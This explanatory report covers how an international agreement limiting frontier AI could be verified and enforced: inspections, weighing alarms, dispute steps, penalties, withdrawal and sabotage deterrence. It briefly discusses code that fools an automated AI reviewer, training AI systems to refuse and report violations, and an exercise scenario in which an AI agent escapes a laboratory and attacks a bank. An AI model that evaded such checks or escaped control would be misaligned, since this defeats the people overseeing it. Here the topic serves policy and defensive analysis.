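| Automated code review | An AI system that screens a laboratory's code and experiment logs | Among the best for declared organisations | Code that nobody submits, or that fools the reviewer |
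| Resident auditors | Inspectors who work full-time inside a laboratory | Second of 12 methods for declared organisations | Work done elsewhere |
| Monitoring of staff computers | Software that records activity on work devices | Third of the same 12 | Personal devices |
| Signed statements | Several employees from different divisions declare that no banned research is under way | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent cheat | Collusion |

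Reviewing large training runs is valuable because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so developers eventually have to test their research at scale. Suppose a team using eight hidden chips finds a way to halve the cost of training. To use it on a large monitored cluster, the team must submit its code, and a screening program compares the code with methods known before the ban. The program reports only the suspicious part, so inspectors don't have to see the rest. The team can still try to disguise the method or find a large hidden cluster, but either would be harder than the original discovery.

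Classifying inference content is useful because a model that can do AI research might do it for any customer who asks. Classification software would have to recognise forbidden research among millions of ordinary programming requests. Companies already use similar software to block other misuse. Scher expects that extending it to AI research would be fairly easy, but that proving to foreign inspectors that it covers all the relevant chips would be very difficult.

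Making the research illegal would reduce it even if violations went undetected. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law, but calls the figure speculative. It also fits companies and universities better than a secret state project, whose staff would be following orders.

### When AI systems do the research

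AI agents could replace many of the people who might otherwise become whistleblowers. In the earlier example, shrinking a project from 200 people to 20 lowers the chance of a report within a year from 87% to 18%. The 20 who remain would probably also be the most trusted. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that automated research could concentrate powerful capabilities in the hands of a few company executives or officials. Small groups could achieve a lot even before AI. *Secret Innovation* traces satellites and the internet to small, secretive teams in national security agencies.

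Even if AI systems did the research, a secret project would need people to order it and to build and maintain its data centres. But many of them would know only that a building was full of computers. Scher concludes that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only computing power, which makes hidden data centres the most serious problem.

Automation could make checking easier on monitored chips, because software can read every request an AI agent receives and every program it writes. Human scientists would find such monitoring intolerable. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train their AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could train that behaviour out, but the people who did so would know why, and any of them could become an informant.

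### Surveillance and academic freedom

A government could also use these checks to control its scientists. Scher lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and leaks of secret information among the dangers. A duty to track where AI researchers work would give any government an excuse to follow those it finds inconvenient. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk because they depend on people choosing to speak.

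Academic freedom would suffer even if every government behaved well. Scientists in monitored fields might have to register their plans and submit papers for review before publication. American law already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret as soon as someone thinks of them, but whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Biologists did accept limits on some genetic experiments after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, but those were voluntary guidelines that scientists wrote themselves.

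Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, including the tracking of researchers. They argue that an unrestricted race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is realistic, and it does not justify any particular check. For example, a treaty might not need software on scientists' computers if inspectors reviewed every large training run.

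The proposals include several limits on these powers. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Automated reviews could be restricted to reporting apparent violations, and researchers could ask the international body to change what it restricts. Baker and colleagues would go further by confining verification to projects that use thousands of chips, which would exempt nearly all universities. That limit would be hard to apply to a ban on research, because a graduate student with one server may develop the next important method.

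Governments could also make forbidden work less attractive. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs and in touch with colleagues abroad. A similar fund for AI researchers would give foreign governments some idea of where the most skilled people were working, and the researchers would have a reason to take part.

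## Judging the evidence and responding to violations

A Verifier is likely to have ambiguous evidence, such as a power reading that nobody can explain, a delivery of memory that doesn't match the number of chips, or a report from an employee with a grudge. It will seldom catch a state running a forbidden model. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation and how to respond.

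### Adding up separate findings

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think that each layer, fully developed, could check a whole agreement by itself, so a Verifier who used several would have several chances to catch a cheat. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

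1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%.

But the layers may share weaknesses. A spy inside the inspectorate could warn the cheat about site visits, interviews and new sensors. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the cheat has such a spy, who defeats all three methods, and that without a spy each method works 71% of the time. Each method still catches half of all violations, but together they catch only 68%, barely more than the two thirds that deterred cheating in the earlier example. Adding more methods with the same weakness could not raise the figure above 70%.

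Checks that look independent can also repeat each other's mistakes. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software that calculated seven published satellite statistics in two ways. The results agreed, but three were wrong, one more than four times too high, because both calculations relied on the same misreading of a satellite catalogue's status codes. When the researchers used the documentation to correct the error, they misread two codes again, and their new checks missed that too. American and Chinese inspectors could make the same kind of mistake if they counted chips separately but used one register that left out a type of chip. To avoid this, they would need to trace every shared definition to its source.

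A Bayesian network can help inspectors avoid counting the same evidence twice. It is a diagram in which arrows connect events, and each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) applies the method to an imaginary nuclear inspection, adapting a design by researchers at AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. The network connects the chance that the host tampered with some measuring devices, the chance that inspectors picked one of those to take apart, and the final judgement on whether the object is a weapon. In an AI inspection, a false chip register would have arrows to both the chip count and the power estimate derived from it. If both looked normal, inspectors would know that they had one piece of reassurance rather than two.

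### What one alarm means

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating. A test catches 90% of violations but also raises an alarm in 10% of honest cases. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 involve cheating and produce 45 alarms, while the 950 honest ones produce 95. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, so

chance of a violation, given an alarm = 45 / 140 ≈ 32%.

A second alarm from an equally accurate but independent test raises the probability to 81%. If the second test finds nothing, the probability falls back to 5%. Repeating the first test with the same faulty meter would add almost no information.

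The answer also depends heavily on how suspicious a government was to begin with.

| Suspicion before testing | After one alarm | After three independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 88% |
| 5% | 32% | 97% |
| 30% | 79% | Over 99% |

Two governments can disagree in good faith about the same alarm, with one nearly certain of cheating and the other inclined to blame the equipment. More independent evidence brings their judgments closer. Nobody has good figures for AI, and the nuclear record is only a partial guide because Baker concentrated on how often inspectors missed violations rather than on false alarms.

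One remedy is to use a simple test everywhere and a better one wherever the first raises an alarm. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes this for spacecraft that would look for nuclear warheads hidden on satellites. Its design has a 90% chance of finding a single warhead in a large constellation and wrongly flags one satellite in a thousand, or at most about ten in all. With one warhead and ten false alarms, the chance that any given alarm was real would be about one in twelve. The inspecting craft would therefore look again from closer range or with a stronger beam before anyone made an accusation. Inspectors of AI sites could similarly put simple power sensors at every site, then use memory checks or re-run jobs where the sensors raised alarms.

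How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If acting against a guilty state brings a benefit B, and acting against an innocent one does harm C, action makes sense when the probability of a violation is above

C / (B + C).

Asking a question does almost no harm, so slight suspicion is enough to justify it. If wrongly imposed sanctions would do as much harm as justified ones do good, the threshold is 50%. A mistaken air strike on a data centre might do nine times as much harm as a justified one does good, which would require 90% confidence. A single alarm that indicates a 32% chance of a violation would justify an inspection, but not sanctions or an air strike.

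### From a question to a finding

Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe steps for a Verifier with ambiguous evidence:

1. Ask for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. Investigate the site or people concerned, for example by re-running a larger sample of their jobs.
3. Use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. People could examine the declared files, starting with the Prover's own employees and, if necessary, ending with the Verifier's.
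4. Demand that the Prover switch off the suspect machines during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, so that a state cannot build up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

Suppose the records of a site with 100,000 H100s leave 5% of the chips' time unexplained, and the operator blames a cooling fault. Inspectors could compare the maintenance records with temperature readings and re-run more of that month's jobs. If doubts remained, they could ask for a week's shutdown. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues assume, a week would cost about $34 million. A shutdown would stop any violation on those machines, but a hostile government could use repeated accusations to hurt a competitor. The agreement could discourage this by making the accuser pay if inspectors found nothing.

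### Who should do the checking

| Body | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each government's own agencies | They can act quickly, without a vote | Other countries can't easily check their evidence |
| A US-China commission | Both sides examine the same evidence | Either side can block a finding |
| A small coalition | It could include countries that control chip supplies | Outsiders may not accept its decisions |
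| A UN body | Almost every country has a say | Slow decisions, and great powers with vetoes in the Security Council |

These can be combined, as when nuclear inspectors rely on national intelligence. A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could stop a violator from buying replacement hardware, because companies in those countries make the essential lithography machines and much of the memory. Washington and Beijing would also find it harder to suppress an awkward finding if other governments had seen the evidence.

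The United Nations has the widest membership but little power to inspect. Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the yearly Dialogue lasts two days, does not negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. It still argues that the UN should lead, because 118 countries are outside the existing international initiatives on AI. It proposes, among other things, a common framework for testing frontier models and shared access to computing.

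More than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, so most UN members would have nothing to inspect. Their consent still matters, because an agreement would limit chips they might want to buy later. Access to computing would give them a reason to join, but no control over decisions. They might reasonably want their own inspectors on the inspection teams, or at least a summary of each finding.

### How the draft agreement would work

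The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most complete example of such a system. An Executive Council of the United States and China would set policy by consensus and provide the budget. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip register, coordinate monitoring and define the technical rules. In an emergency, its director could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Both countries would also run their own verification programmes.

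A dispute would go through these stages:

1. One country raises a concern. The other must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection.
3. If the Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.
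4. Inspectors whom both sides have approved enter the site and report only what bears on the agreement. A country has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

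The voting rule is a serious flaw. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. A finding against either would also need the accused country's vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, does not let the accused country refuse an inspection. The draft could similarly give each founder a fixed number of inspections a year that the other cannot refuse.

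Without that change, the procedure works mainly against third countries. Against each other, the two founders would rely on their own intelligence, routine inspections at declared sites and the threat of acting alone. Under the draft, any party with credible evidence may take Protective Actions, and the others should not retaliate. The Council would review each action, but the country that took it could again veto a finding that the action went too far.

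Under the limit of 20 inspections, a country also cannot demand one for every alarm, because daily power monitoring alone could raise more than 100 false alarms a year. The Technical Body would have to resolve most alarms with questions and routine checks.

Countries outside the Council could raise disputes, request inspections and attend a review conference every three years. They could also keep using AI chips under supervision, which is meant to be their main reward for joining the agreement. But they would have no vote, and the Council could amend the agreement without their consent. The Council may add members, though the draft leaves the choice to negotiation. Governments with large armies or important chip companies would probably demand a Council seat before they joined.

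Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, and might lose the right to rent chips abroad. Scher and colleagues have a reason to be strict, as they estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if both countries paused, another country would catch up in perhaps two years. Most contentiously, outsiders could also face Protective Actions. The draft justifies these as self-defence under the UN Charter, but a country that never signed would not have agreed to treat an attack on its data centres as self-defence.

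### Incident notices and joint exercises

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for this agreement, and outline gradual steps towards it. The first step is to make declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids or hospitals. Later, the two countries would exchange confidential lists of data centres and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and try out ways of checking compliance only after that.

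Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a more modest arrangement: a standing forum where officials would agree on definitions, share information, notify each other of incidents and review them afterwards. They model it on the agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. In their reading of past dialogues, talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* recommends a similar start, with a working group that first shares information with little downside to disclosing, before moving on to technical cooperation.

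The incident channel of September 2026 could become part of such a forum. Bessent still described it as a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The two governments could test it in an exercise that gives each of them half the facts about an invented accident, such as an AI agent escaping from an American laboratory and attacking a Chinese bank. Officials would find out whether they knew whom to call, which records they could share and how long an answer took.

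Notices and exercises could make later verification more accurate, although they do not show whether anyone is keeping a limit. If a state has already reported a cooling failure, for instance, inspectors have a less alarming explanation for a strange power reading. A standing forum would also give states a place to ask for an explanation, which is the first step in any dispute.

### Penalties, and whether they come in time

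Baker and colleagues list several possible responses to a serious violation, including sanctions, export controls, the loss of shared AI benefits, cyberattacks and military strikes. The other side could also resume the activity that the agreement had limited. Baker and colleagues note that these responses hurt both sides, so the best outcome is for the threat alone to deter a violation.

Cutting off a violator's chip supply works slowly as a punishment, because the violator keeps the chips it has. The United States has also weakened this threat against China by already restricting chip exports. To use chip access as a reward for good behaviour, Washington would first have to offer China better access than it has now. The other state could respond faster by resuming its own training, which would also stop the violator from getting far ahead. But if both governments signed because they feared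 losing control of AI, a second unrestricted project would add to the danger.

A response is in time only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the violator needs.

Suppose it takes 20 days to get from an alarm to a finding: the draft's five days for an explanation, one for access to the site, and two weeks for the inspection and a decision. A violator could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days with 10,000 H100s, or 10^27 in the same time with a million, so the alarm has to come by the ninth day for the finding to come in time. Sensors at a declared site might raise it that early, but an informant or a satellite analyst could easily take months to notice a hidden site.

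Permanent inspectors like those AI Frontiers proposes would save time, because they could question staff and examine the machines without waiting for a special vote. A low limit also gives the Verifier more time. If a cheating state needed 10^26 FLOP to gain a real advantage and had 10,000 hidden chips, it would cross the draft's limit of 10^24 in three days. It would need another nine months to reach its goal, so the first violation would serve as an early warning if someone detected it.

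No inspection system can stop a government from breaking the agreement openly. A state that expelled the inspectors and used a million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month, long before sanctions had much effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Destroying the world's AI chips and factories might extend the time needed to a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. They instead keep the chips and mention stronger safeguards that countries could add, such as switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, though few governments would willingly give a rival such a switch.

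### How an agreement ends

An agreement also needs rules for lifting its limits, because AI may become safer or the limits may stop working. Finke distinguishes between relaxing a limit, for instance by allowing more compute, and ending the agreement.

| Question | Scher and colleagues' draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Indefinitely | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
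| Who proposes relaxing it? | The Council or the Technical Body | A new organisation set up during the five years |
| How much notice must a leaving state give? | 12 months | 4 months |
| What must it do before leaving? | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Nothing further |

Finke's conditions for relaxing the limits would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. It is hard to find conditions that are both accurate and easy to check. A fixed date is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety, and developers could spend the last year before it preparing for a race. A period without AI accidents seems more relevant, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Scientific progress in controlling AI would be the most accurate condition, though experts may disagree about whether it has happened.

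The two plans also favour different countries if talks fail. Under the draft, the limits stay until both founders agree to relax them, which suits a government that fears AI or is behind. Under Finke's plan, a government eager to resume can reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke's plan is probably easier to sign because neither side has to trust the other with a permanent veto, but it puts a deadline on the safety research.

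Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than the notice required by about 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. Scher and colleagues worry more that a member will leave in order to race. They would make it give up its means of racing before it leaves, and keep the threat of Protective Actions afterwards. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so a determined government might ignore the exit rules.

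### Could the threat of sabotage replace inspection?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states may restrain each other without a treaty. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival might use the system to dominate it, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either way, the state would rather wreck the project than wait. If each side knows this, neither has much reason to start such a project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

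Relying on the threat of sabotage has some advantages over a treaty. States do not have to sign anything, admit inspectors or trust their rivals' promises. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this as a possible default if states do nothing else. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or tampering with a model and, in extreme cases, extend to destroying data centres or chip factories. But the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and had the means to stop it.

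That first condition raises most of the verification problem again. An attack after a training run is over may also come too late. False alarms become much more dangerous too. On the earlier figures, a government that attacked after a single alarm would hit an innocent project about two times out of three.

Better security could undermine the second condition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) asks how vulnerable a large, state-backed AI project would be to hackers. If the project could resist hacking and other forms of sabotage, rivals could threaten it only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. This order makes escalation less likely while the milder methods work, but it does not solve the problem of a project that only missiles could stop.

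They would answer the broader objection by saying that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, whatever outsiders think of sabotage. This has some historical support. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran continued enriching uranium after Stuxnet, so the attack delayed the programme but did not deter Iran. The United States and China could also do each other far more damage in retaliation than Iran could do to either of its attackers.

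Sabotage would be less reckless as a backup to inspections, which could show whether a suspected project was real before anyone attacked it. But the threat of sabotage would make inspections harder to arrange, because a government that expects an attack has good reason to hide its data centres.
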